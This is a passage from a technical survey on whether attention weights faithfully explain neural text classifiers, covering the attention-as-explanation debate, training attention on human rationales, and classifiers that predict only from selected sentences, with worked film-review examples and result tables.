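The part in brackets is the vector's score for the predicted label minus its probability-weighted average score across all labels. The gradient is therefore zero for a vector that raises every logit equally. Multiplying the gradient by α_i extends the earlier calculation of weight times score to any number of labels.

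Removing items in order of attention usually changed the label sooner than removing them in random order, but ranking them by gradient worked better than ranking by attention. Of the 16 networks with layers that mix context, ten needed fewer removals with the gradient ranking than with the attention ranking on more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

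Removing the item with the highest attention weight changed more labels than removing the item with the highest gradient in 14 of the 24 networks, which included eight without context layers. Removing the top item by gradient times attention weight changed more labels than removing the top item by attention weight alone in all 24. The attention weight therefore carries information about importance, but a developer who displays only the weight leaves out information that the network has already computed.

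Serrano and Smith also found that decisions changed after far fewer removals in the networks without context layers, and in those networks attention ranked items about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for words without context. However, hierarchical networks without these layers were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points less accurate than those with recurrent layers.

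Removing a sentence's vector is a different test from deleting its text. In the film review example, setting S5's weight to zero lowers the probability of "negative" only from 0.91 to 0.87, because half of S4's vector still comes from S5. Deleting the text of S5, while keeping the other weights in proportion, lowers it to 0.57. The 9% to 14% figure may therefore understate how often the top sentence's text was necessary. The figure is still good evidence against reading the weight as the importance of the vector. Serrano and Smith think an attention-based explanation should at least support that reading.

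### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison of attention weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing, but not the search for alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the attention distribution "is not a primitive", meaning that nobody can freely swap the weights in a trained network. One component computes the weights, and training adjusts it together with the layers that use them. Jain and Wallace disconnected the weights from that component and searched for new ones separately for each text. No trained network had produced these alternatives, so Wiegreffe and Pinter see no reason to treat them as equally good explanations. They add that an average IMDB review has 179 words, each with a weight, and that the classifier combines them all into a single number,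 so it would be surprising if no alternative weights existed.

They also reject the idea that an explanation must be the only one possible. In the film review, S4 and S5 each support a negative label, and a person who cites only S4 has said nothing false. Jain and Wallace had conceded that attention might give sufficient reasons without giving all of them, but they think a model should highlight every plausible explanation.

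Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests, using the same kind of network and six of the same datasets. First, they trained networks with equal attention weights on all words. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but by less than 0.01 on the Stanford snippets and the two news datasets. They conclude that the news datasets can't show whether attention explains predictions, because attention barely improves performance on them.

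Second, they trained the network repeatedly from different random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary by chance. The weights hardly varied on the Stanford snippets, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace look less remarkable.

Third, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole new network to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This avoids their objection to swapping weights, because one trained network now produces the alternative weights for every text. The new networks matched the original networks' F1 on four datasets, with average divergences between the two sets of weights of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports Jain and Wallace to some extent, but they call Jain and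 Wallace's result a considerable exaggeration. When they pushed the weights further apart, F1 on IMDB was still 0.905 at a divergence of 0.62, but F1 on diabetes had dropped to 0.690 at 0.65.

The fourth test gives attention the strongest support. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simple classifier that processes each word without its context, and gave it fixed weights from various sources. If a set of weights contains information about which words matter, it should help this classifier too. The table gives F1 scores.

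| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford snippets | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original network's weights were more useful than those the simple classifier learned itself. The imitator's weights were much worse on three of the four datasets, even though its predictions were nearly the same as the original's. The exception was anaemia, where the imitator's weights had stayed closer to the original's. Attention weights are therefore not arbitrary, and a heatmap built to look different is usually worse at locating informative words.

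However, a word can be informative in general without having affected a particular prediction. "Awful" is useful to any classifier of film reviews, even if the original network didn't rely on it for a particular review. The fourth test shows that attention weights highlight good evidence for the task, but not that the network used that evidence.

The objection to swapping weights works well against treating an invented heatmap as an equal rival to the real one. It has less force against Serrano and Smith, who asked whether a sentence's vector affected the output of a final layer and made no claim about rival heatmaps. Changing the input to that layer is a reasonable way to answer their question, though it can produce a document vector unlike those in training. Deleting text raises the same problem.

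Wiegreffe and Pinter think the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. If they want a plausible justification, there can be more than one, and people have to judge the highlights. When the question is whether high weights on certain words led the network to its prediction, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that it is a problem if very different weights give the same output. They say their own results should make researchers hesitate before treating attention as the one true, faithful account. A developer who displays a sentence as the reason for a label is usually claiming that the sentence led the classifier to that label.

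### Agreement with people and effect on the output

In the ERASER benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues scored attention over words, so the two kinds of explanation can be compared. In the table below, agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, measured against human marks. Comprehensiveness is averaged over deletions of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

| Dataset | Classifier's F1 | Agreement: attention | Agreement: random | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Comprehensiveness: LIME |
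|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.429 | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | −0.001 | 0.006 |
| BoolQ | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Film reviews | 0.970 | 0.417 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.058 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.870 | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.212 |

On Evidence Inference, attention matched the doctors' marks far better than chance, yet deleting the words with the most attention had no effect on the prediction. This is only weak evidence of plausibility without faithfulness, because the classifier was poor. Its F1 was 0.429 on a task with three labels, and even the best method, gradients, had a comprehensiveness of only 0.046. If a classifier makes little use of any of the text, no ranking of words can score well on comprehensiveness. The BoolQ classifier was also weak, with an F1 about as good as random guessing.

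FEVER is a better test because the classifier was accurate. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.212 on average, so some words clearly affected the prediction. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered it by 0.037, about the same as deleting random words. Attention also didn't match the human marks on FEVER. On film reviews, attention did better than chance on both measures, though LIME's words again had more effect on the output. How well attention works seems to depend heavily on the task and the classifier, so a good result on reviews is only weak evidence that it will work on claims.

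### Attention in transformers

The FEVER and film-review classifiers used BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large amount of text, with a recurrent layer and a single attention layer on top. A standard transformer classifier has no such final attention layer. Each of its many layers has several attention heads, and each head computes a weight for every pair of words. Getting a single weight for a sentence therefore requires choosing which heads and layers to use and how to combine their word-pair weights.

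Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information passes through the whole network. Relevance propagation starts from the label's score and distributes it backwards through the attention layers and the layers between them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both as standard methods for transformers, and repeats the criticism that different attention weights can produce the same output.

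Researchers still disagree about whether attention in transformers faithfully explains a model's behaviour. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) says the question "remains contested", and Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, a survey since extended to work from 2025, also treat it as open. Both sides' objections from the debate over earlier architectures still apply. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) argues, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, that altering the attention weights without retraining breaks their connection with the rest of the model. It adds that attention in a transformer influences the output only indirectly, so a test based on the output may miss what the weights do show.

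Most of the original evidence came from small recurrent classifiers. Much of the recent evidence, which agrees with it, comes from transformers that perform other tasks, such as the language models that Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a transformer that processes sequences of numbers. The position with the largest measured effect on the output had an attention weight below 0.01, and one of the two positions with the most attention was not among the ten with the largest effects.

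*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models told not to say a particular word. The average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the models said it anyway and 0.012 when they did not. A developer looking only at these weights could not have distinguished the failures from the successes.

Attention can still help to predict influence if researchers calibrate it against deletion, as Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, did for language models that generate text. Their method scores a source s, which can be a whole sentence, as follows:

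score(s) = Σ θ_h A_h(s)

Here A_h(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the words of the source, averaged over the words of the response, and θ_h is a learned coefficient for that head. The method learns the coefficients by deleting random parts of many training examples and recording how the probability of the model's response changes. It can then compute the scores for a new example from the attention weights without deleting anything.

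The heads differ greatly in usefulness. When a model answers a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game, one head gives large weights to the three distances in the response, while two others give them to apparently unrelated text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that averaging all the heads can be quite inaccurate, but that their learned combination is about as reliable as methods that repeat the deletions for every example, and several times more efficient. This is good evidence that attention contains information about influence. However, the method needs deletion to learn which heads are reliable, and it was tested on generated answers rather than document labels.

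Another approach is to control how much each attended item contributes. Yu and Ha (2026), in *Warranted Attention*, multiply each weighted vector by a learned "gate" between 0.05 and 1, without rescaling the results to add up to one. They tested this with RoBERTa on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers draw on several passages, where the model had to pick the supporting passages. The average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for irrelevant ones, but the share of selected passages that were not supporting fell only from 22.7% to 22.2%. Even a clear difference between gates can therefore make little difference to what the model selects.

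Developers still display attention weights. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo et al. (2025) built a transformer classifier for medical research articles that highlights text by attention weight. They studied whether users find the highlights helpful, which is a question about plausibility.

Some newer classifiers avoid part of the problem by using a transformer only to produce sentence vectors. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a legal case. The classifier converts each sentence of the case description into a vector separately and ignores sentence order. It then computes a different set of attention weights for each law, using a query based on the law's text. A sentence about a fabricated document can therefore have a large weight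 for the law on forgery and a small one for the law on rioting.

In this design, a weight on a sentence's vector is also a weight on that sentence's text, and it applies to a particular label. The weight doesn't equal the sentence's contribution to the prediction, because a later layer replaces negative numbers with zero after the weighted sum, which means the sentences' contributions aren't additive. But the classifier is easy to test because deleting a sentence leaves every other sentence's vector unchanged, so removing the text gives the same answer as removing the vector.

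## Training attention to match human marks

Attention learned from labels alone often falls on text that people would not mark and that has little effect on the prediction. Supervised attention adds a training penalty that grows as the attention weights move away from an annotator's marks. The penalty is meant to shift attention toward the marked text, and researchers have often assumed that it also makes the classifier rely on that text. Zhang and colleagues' network also learns from marks, but it has no such penalty while it learns to label documents.

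### A loss with two parts

Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss. With supervised attention, the loss for one document is

L = L_label + λ D(A, Â)

L_label is the classification loss, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Â is the list of attention weights, A is a target list made from the marks, and D measures the distance between them. The constant λ sets how much that distance counts.

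The usual target spreads the weight evenly over the marked text. If the annotator marked m sentences, each of them has a target of 1/m and every other sentence has a target of zero. One common distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(A, Â) = Σ A_i ln(A_i / Â_i)

Unmarked sentences add nothing to this sum. But the attention weights must add up to one, so any weight on an unmarked sentence leaves less for the marked ones.

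In the film review, the annotator marked only S4 ("The film ultimately fails"), so the target is 1 for S4 and 0 for the rest. The attention-based classifier in the first example gave S4 a weight of 0.35, so the distance is ln(1/0.35) = 1.05. If the annotator had also marked S5 ("I cannot recommend it"), the target would be 0.5 for each marked sentence and the distance would be 0.52. A network that put 0.1 on S4 and 0.9 on S5 would have almost the same distance, 0.51, even though it gave no weight to the unmarked sentences. This is because the target gives the marked sentences equal weight, although the annotator never said they were equally important.

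Suppose only S4 is marked, λ is 0.3, and training raises S4's weight to 0.90 and lowers the others to 0.025 each. The effect depends on what S4's vector contains. The table uses the same sentence scores as before (0, −2, −2, 1 and 6). "Separate" means each vector comes from its own sentence, and "mixed" means a lower layer blends in half of the next sentence, as in the earlier recurrent example.

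| Weight on S4 | Vectors | Probability of "negative" | Classification loss | Distance | Total loss | Contribution of S4's text | Contribution of S5's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Separate | 0.78 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | Separate | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | Mixed | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 2.85 |

With separate vectors, the new weights make S4 the main support for the label, so highlighting S4 now fairly reflects what the classifier relies on. The classifier is less confident because it now makes little use of S5. With mixed vectors, the highlight is the same, but most of the support comes from S5. This arrangement also has by far the lowest loss, so training pushes a network to mix its vectors if it can.

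The distance depends only on the attention weights and the human marks, so the loss directly rewards agreement with people. It makes the highlights more faithful only if the rest of the network comes to depend on the text that receives the attention. Supervising attention can improve label accuracy, agreement with people or faithfulness without improving the other two.

### Short marks and long marks

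In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained attention over the words in a sentence. Their classifier judged how one party in the sentence regards or affects another. In "I respect my collaborator", for example, the marked word is "respect" and the label is positive. Their network had a recurrent layer and one attention layer, and they trained it using the loss above with λ set to 0.3. When the two parties had no relation, the attention target was an equal weight on every word.

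The experiments used two collections, MPQA, which covers opinions, and GFBF ("good for, bad for"), which covers people and events that help or harm others. Each collection was tested with and without unrelated pairs. Training the attention raised scores by 4.9 to 8.3 points across the four tests, while having the network predict the marks as a side task raised them by 0.6 to 4.7 points. About 100 marked examples were enough for a gain of roughly 2.5 points.

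To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and recorded which one lowered the classifier's confidence most. They then counted the checks, or "probes", a person would need to find that word by going through the words in descending order of attention. For correct predictions on GFBF, this took an average of 8.46 probes with ordinary attention and 2.02 with trained attention. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare and is too expensive", ordinary attention fell on "Medicare", while trained attention fell on "hurt".

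The ordinary attention on GFBF was worse than random. On average, 78% of it lay on words ranked above the most influential one, against 50% expected by chance. Training reduced that share to 10%. So accuracy, agreement with people and faithfulness all improved on GFBF.

On MPQA, crowd workers preferred the trained attention in 34.7% of comparisons and the ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But checking words in order of trained attention took 16.98 probes to reach the most influential word, with 69% of the attention on words ranked above it, which is worse than random order. The main results give no matching figures for ordinary attention on MPQA, so it is unclear whether training made attention more or less faithful.

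Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the marks is responsible. GFBF marks average fewer than two words, while MPQA marks average more than four. In one MPQA sentence, the annotator marked "dissatisfaction over", so the even target assigns as much attention to "over" as to "dissatisfaction". The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by shortening the marks. If it is right, spreading the target over every word of a marked sentence would probably work even worse. A network that gives each sentence a single weight would avoid that problem, but not the problem of mixed vectors.

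### Changing one layer

Zhong and colleagues also point out that a network may reach its prediction by a route separate from attention. A transformer has many layers in which this can happen. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested for this in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a transformer on the Stanford film snippets and penalised the difference between the human rationales and the attention in its final layer. They then scored each word's importance with other methods that the penalty did not target.

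The table includes two of these methods, attention rollout (introduced in the previous section) and DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network to the label's score. Agreement is 100 if a method ranks every marked word above every unmarked one, and about 50 for a random ranking.

| Training | F1: new snippets | F1: full film reviews | Agreement: final-layer attention | Agreement: rollout | Agreement: DecompX |
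|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on final-layer attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 |
| Rollout forced to match the marks | 91.1 | 89.6 | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 |

The penalty more than doubled the final layer's attention's agreement with the human marks but did not change the agreement of rollout or DecompX. One other method's score rose slightly, from 59.0 to 64.5. When the researchers looked at each layer separately, only the top one had changed. A developer who displayed the final layer's attention would therefore see an explanation that looked much more human, even though the model's computation was nearly the same.

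Ferreira and colleagues got the classifier to rely on the marked words only when they required a measure that covers the whole network to match the marks closely. Every method then agreed better with people, but the classifier became less accurate. Requiring a gradient-based measure to match lowered performance more, reducing F1 on the full film reviews to 75.8. One likely reason for these losses is that unmarked words contain useful evidence, as S5 does in the film review.

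These results come from one model and from sentiment alone, and DecompX and rollout are approximations. Still, the conclusion about final-layer attention would be wrong only if several different methods all missed the same change. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) treats the words that receive the most supervised attention as the model's "rationale" for its decision. That interpretation needs a separate test of faithfulness, because the training would make those words look right whether or not the model relied on them.

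Penalising the output instead of the attention weights avoids part of the problem. In *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022) trained BERT to be more confident in the correct label when given either the whole document or only its marked sentences than when given the document without those sentences. Their classifier reached 80% accuracy on film reviews with 23 training documents, while BERT trained without the marks needed 73.

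### When marks raise accuracy

The final-layer penalty improved accuracy on texts unlike the training data. F1 rose by 2.1 points on full film reviews and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on three other review collections, but did not rise on new snippets. Greater reliance on the marked words is unlikely to be the cause, because that reliance hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues trained each classifier from 15 random starting points, and much of the average gain came from fewer runs doing badly.

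*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested a similar penalty on the last layer of four small language models. Its 14 tasks came from six datasets covering arguments, film snippets, hate speech, pairs of sentences, grammatical phrases and named entities. Many of the average gains mentioned earlier were unreliable. Across three random seeds, five of BERT's six gains looked consistent, but none of GPT-Neo's six did.

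BERT's largest gain was in recognising arguments. The penalty raised its F1 by 14% on topics absent from the training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. Marks may help on new topics by directing the classifier away from topic-specific vocabulary. The other three models showed no consistent gain on new topics, so the result is promising for BERT but does not establish a general rule.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tried to predict which marks would help. They first compared an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on the marked text alone with its accuracy on full texts. Then they trained classifiers in which one part predicts the marks and another predicts the label. In the basic version, the second part reads only the text that the first part marks.

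| Dataset | BERT on full texts | Same BERT on marked text only | Plain version trained on marks | Best version trained on marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| E-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | 87.8% | 90.1% |

Human marks helped most on MultiRC, where BERT did much better when the unmarked sentences were removed. On E-SNLI, where predictions from the marked words alone were poor, the final gain of 0.4 points was not statistically significant. The gains are probably slightly overestimated because the best version was chosen from 36 or 72 combinations of settings. None of the three datasets involves sentiment, where evidence is often scattered and redundant.

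Missing marks did more harm than extra ones. On MultiRC, the marked text stayed more useful than the full text until the researchers had randomly deleted about 40% of the marked words. Adding the same number of unmarked words had a much smaller effect. The best MultiRC classifier therefore used a heavier penalty for missing a marked word than for including an unmarked one, and it marked whole sentences. Similarly, in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, training on every word that any annotator had marked as evidence of hate speech mostly worked better than training only on words that all annotators had marked.

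This is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' preference for concise marks, because extra words can be harmless for accuracy and still make attention a poor guide to the most influential word. Annotators face a trade-off if their marks will serve both accuracy and explanation.

Some marks mislead a classifier even when they are reasonable. On MultiRC, BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of examples when given only the marked sentences. It would have answered about a quarter of those correctly from the full text. Carton and colleagues left such marks out of training, but this made no difference on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on FEVER and E-SNLI, perhaps because there were fewer marks to learn from.

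A good highlight doesn't guarantee a correct label either. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator didn't mark the statement that Legendary belongs to the Wanda Group. The best classifier highlighted that statement but still labelled the claim as supported.

On all three datasets, the best version only tagged each word as important or unimportant, and the part that predicts the label could read everything, including the words tagged unimportant. This improved accuracy and agreement with people, but Carton and colleagues acknowledge that it gives only a weak guarantee that the classifier uses the text it displays.

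### More marks or more documents

Metzner and colleagues found that extra labelled cancer pathology reports improved accuracy more than the same number of marked passages. They had first tried using the marks inside the network. Predicting the marks as a side task left accuracy at 88.1%, the same as without marks. A network with an extra attention layer that used the marks as a mask reached 89.7%, but a network with a different attention mechanism and no marks reached 89.8%, so the marks may have contributed nothing.

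Extra reports outperformed marked passages by even more on a second score, the F1 averaged over all 69 cancer sites, which counts rare and common sites equally. For the more elaborate classifier, this score rose from 59.7 to 61.7 with marked passages and to 62.5 with extra reports. For the simpler one, it rose by only 0.4 points with the passages and by 4.4 with the reports.

However, the comparison uses equal numbers of items, which may not take equal effort. The passages came from reports already in the training set, so they added no new cases, but a specialist already reading a report can highlight a few words fairly quickly. Metzner and colleagues agree that marking and labelling at the same time gives the most benefit for the effort. The marks came from a quality check of software that had already coded the reports. Specialists highlighted evidence when they disagreed with the software's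 top-ranked diagnosis, so the marked reports may not be typical.

Training on the marked passages made the classifier's attention more plausible, but only when the training data also included full reports. Training on passages alone gave the lowest overlap with the specialists' marks. A classifier trained only on short, relevant passages has little training in finding them in a long report.

### Why sufficiency is a poor guide to useful marks

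*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested whether training on rationales helps more when the rationales alone are enough for a confident prediction. It found no reliable link between a dataset's sufficiency score and the benefit of training on its marks. For BERT, better sufficiency went with larger gains, but the correlation of −0.49 was based on six data points and was not statistically significant. For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent.

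The researchers suggest renaming sufficiency "contextual impact" because it measures the effect of putting the unmarked text back. A score near zero means the unmarked text makes little difference overall, and a negative score means it lowers the classifier's confidence in the label. In one of their examples, the classifier was more confident that a film snippet was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole snippet.

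The film review shows how a good sufficiency score can mislead, because S4 gets one without being strong evidence for the first attention-based classifier. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.78 for the full review and 0.73 for S4 alone, so S4 has a sufficiency of 0.05. The difference is small because the praise in S2 and S3 nearly cancels the effect of S5.

The researchers expected good sufficiency to go with correct predictions on individual texts, but in some models they found the reverse. When BERT trained on human marks classified arguments on new topics, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest contextual impact than on the tenth with the lowest. They take this as a sign that the context affects the prediction. Some of the gap may be an effect of arithmetic if the scores use the probability of the correct label. That probability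 can fall a long way only if it starts high, when the prediction is usually right, and it can rise a long way only if it starts low.

Metzner and colleagues tried filtering the marked passages by sufficiency, dropping those with the worst scores before training. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points compared with using all the passages. For the simpler classifier, the F1 averaged over cancer sites rose by 1.5 points with a mild filter and by 0.9 with a strict one. For the other classifier, it rose by 0.3 points with the mild filter and fell by 0.7 with the strict one.

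## Classifiers that read only the sentences they select

Attention leaves it uncertain whether a classifier relied on the sentence it displays. A different design reduces that uncertainty by limiting what the classifier can read. One part of the model, the selector, picks some of the text, and another, the predictor, computes the label from that text alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such models as inherently faithful. On the ERASER benchmark, they scored these models only on label prediction and agreement with human marks, and skipped the deletion tests.

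### What the guarantee covers

Let s(x) be the text selected from document x, and let f be the predictor. The output is

ŷ = f(s(x))

so two documents with the same selected text must get the same label. Suppose the selector picks only S4 ("The film ultimately fails") from the film review. Someone could then change S2 from "The two leads are fun to watch" to "The two leads are dreadful", and the output would stay exactly the same as long as the selector still picked S4.

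The predictor reads only the selected sentences, but changing an unselected sentence might still change the label, because the selector usually reads the whole document. The changed sentence could displace one that was selected before. A selector can even signal the label to the predictor through its choice of sentences.

The model must also discard the other sentences before any layer combines information across sentences. Otherwise, S4's vector may still contain information from S5 ("I cannot recommend it"). DeYoung and colleagues add that the selector and the predictor must be independent of each other.

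In tasks with a question or a claim, the predictor reads the question or claim along with the selected sentences. Lehman and colleagues gave one network only the question about a clinical trial, and it reached an F1 of 0.472. A network without attention that read both the question and the article reached 0.440. So even if the displayed sentence is the only part of the document that the predictor read, it may have contributed little to the answer.

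The selected sentence may not have been necessary either. If someone deletes S4, the selector may pick S5, and the predictor may output "negative" again. S4's comprehensiveness would then be near zero, even though the predictor had read only S4.

### Training the selector and the predictor

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained both parts together, using only document labels. Their selector gives each word a probability of being picked. If z_t is 1 when it picks word t and 0 when it doesn't, the cost of a selection is the predictor's error plus

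λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The first term penalises every word picked, which keeps selections short. The second penalises every switch between picked and unpicked words, which favours unbroken phrases. Three adjacent words in the middle of a text involve two switches, while three scattered words involve six. In their main experiments, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁, so the total penalty would be 7λ₁ for the adjacent words and 15λ₁ for the scattered ones.

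Each word is either in or out, so the selector can't learn from ordinary gradients. Lei and colleagues instead sample a few selections for each text, compute the cost of each, and move the selector's parameters θ in the opposite direction to the average of

cost(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

where p(z | x) is the probability of the sampled selection. Over many texts, this makes cheap selections more likely.

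"Rationalizing Neural Predictions" tests its word selector on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. Annotators had labelled each sentence in about 1,000 of the reviews with the aspect it discusses. For appearance, 96.3% of the words the selector picked were in sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words that an attention network weighted most. So the selector usually found the right part of the review, but this doesn't show that the words it picked justify the rating, because the annotators had labelled topics, not evidence.

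Training the selector and predictor jointly is unstable. One reason, described in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025), is that the selector starts by picking words more or less at random, and if the predictor adapts to those words too quickly, the two can settle into a poor arrangement. Jain and colleagues found that jointly trained models tend to select either everything or nothing. Across five random starting points, F1 scores for one version of Lei and colleagues' method ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on the Stanford film snippets. The basic design is still in use, though. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) builds on it, with one penalty that steers the selection towards a set share of the text and another that keeps it coherent.

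Where people have marked the evidence, the selector and the predictor can be trained separately. Lehman and colleagues trained a selector to recognise sentences containing any of the words doctors had marked, then trained a predictor to answer from the selected sentences. This pipeline is simpler to train, but the predictor can't correct a bad selection. Two neural versions had F1 scores of 0.402 and 0.417, lower than the network that was given only the question. When the researchers supplied the doctors' evidence directly, F1 rose to 0.739, so finding the evidence was much harder than interpreting it. On average, the better selector ranked marked words above 86% of the unmarked ones. In an article of about 150 sentences, roughly 20 would still rank ahead of the evidence. DeYoung and colleagues later used BERT for both parts and reached 0.708 on their version of the data.

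Jain and colleagues take the selection from a third source, the importance scores of another classifier. They train an ordinary classifier on full texts, score the words by its attention or gradients, and keep a fixed share of each text, either the top-scoring words or the top-scoring unbroken passage. They then train a new classifier on the extracted text alone. The importance scores don't have to be faithful, because only the new classifier is guaranteed to use nothing but the extracted text. That text may be a poor explanation of the first classifier's predictions.

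The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each method.

| Dataset | Share of text kept | Classifier reading full text | Selection by importance scores | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford film snippets | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
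| MultiRC | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Discarding 70% of a film review cost the classifier about one point, while discarding 80% of a one-sentence snippet cost nine.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to choose labels from the extracted passages. On film reviews, people were right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for random passages of the same length. On MultiRC, they were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for random passages and 87% for the human-marked evidence. The extracted MultiRC passages helped people little, yet the classifier did only slightly better with the full text, so it probably made little use of the evidence that helped people.

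### Classifying each sentence alone

Glockner and colleagues do without a separate selector. They use one BERT network to classify every sentence of a document by itself, and the most confident sentence decides the label. Training works as follows:

1. The network reads sentence i, along with the question or claim if there is one, and computes a logit for each label. It also processes the question or claim with no sentence at all.
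2. The sentence's confidence, c_i, is its largest logit.
3. The sentence's loss, l_i, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label.
4. A softmax turns the confidences into weights: w_i = exp(c_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j / τ).
5. Training reduces the weighted sum of the losses, Σ w_i l_i.

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour the most confident sentence. The table shows the calculation for three sentences of the film review, with τ = 1 and invented logits. The correct label is "negative".

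| Sentence | Positive logit | Negative logit | Confidence | Weight | Loss | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2: "The two leads are fun to watch." | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 0.77 |
| S1: "The director's last film came out in 1997." | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| S4: "The film ultimately fails." | −0.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

S4 has the highest confidence, so the classifier outputs "negative" and displays S4. A temperature of 0.5 would raise S4's weight to 0.88 and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 0.53, but the classifier would still take its label from S4 in either case.

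The network can reduce the total loss by assigning higher confidence to sentences that reveal the correct label and lower confidence to the rest. The softmax makes the weights add up to one, so the network can't ignore every sentence. If training multiplied each loss by its raw confidence instead, the network could lower the total without limit by making all the confidences more and more negative.

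The classifier therefore outputs the label with the largest logit in any sentence. Since a sentence's logits don't depend on the other sentences, a developer can use the table to see how deleting a sentence would affect the label. Without S4, the largest logit is 2.0, from S2, and the label changes to "positive".

However, a sentence can have high confidence without giving either class a high probability. A sentence with logits of 5.0 and 4.9 would be selected over S4, although it gives "positive" a probability of only 0.52. Training discourages this, because such a sentence would have a large weight and a considerable loss, but the selection rule allows it.

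Glockner and colleagues can also train the network on human marks by adding a second loss, which treats each sentence's confidence as a yes-or-no prediction of whether an annotator marked it. In the film review, this loss would push S2's confidence down and S4's up. For a marked sentence, it uses the correct label's logit even if another is larger, so confidence in the wrong label doesn't lower the loss.

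### Results with and without human marks

The table gives label accuracy and sentence F1 against the human marks, both as percentages. The figures for full-text BERT and the single-sentence classifiers are averages over three random starting points.

| Classifier | FEVER: accuracy | FEVER: sentence F1 | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: sentence F1 | Films: accuracy | Films: sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
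| BERT on full text | 90.2 | – | 67.7 | – | 90.1 | – |
| BERT pipeline trained on marks | 87.8 | 88.0 | 65.0 | 41.6 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| Single sentence, no marks | 90.1 | 79.7 | 66.8 | 21.4 | 60.6 | 40.4 |
| Single sentence, with marks | 90.7 | 91.9 | 69.1 | 46.1 | 85.8 | 72.6 |

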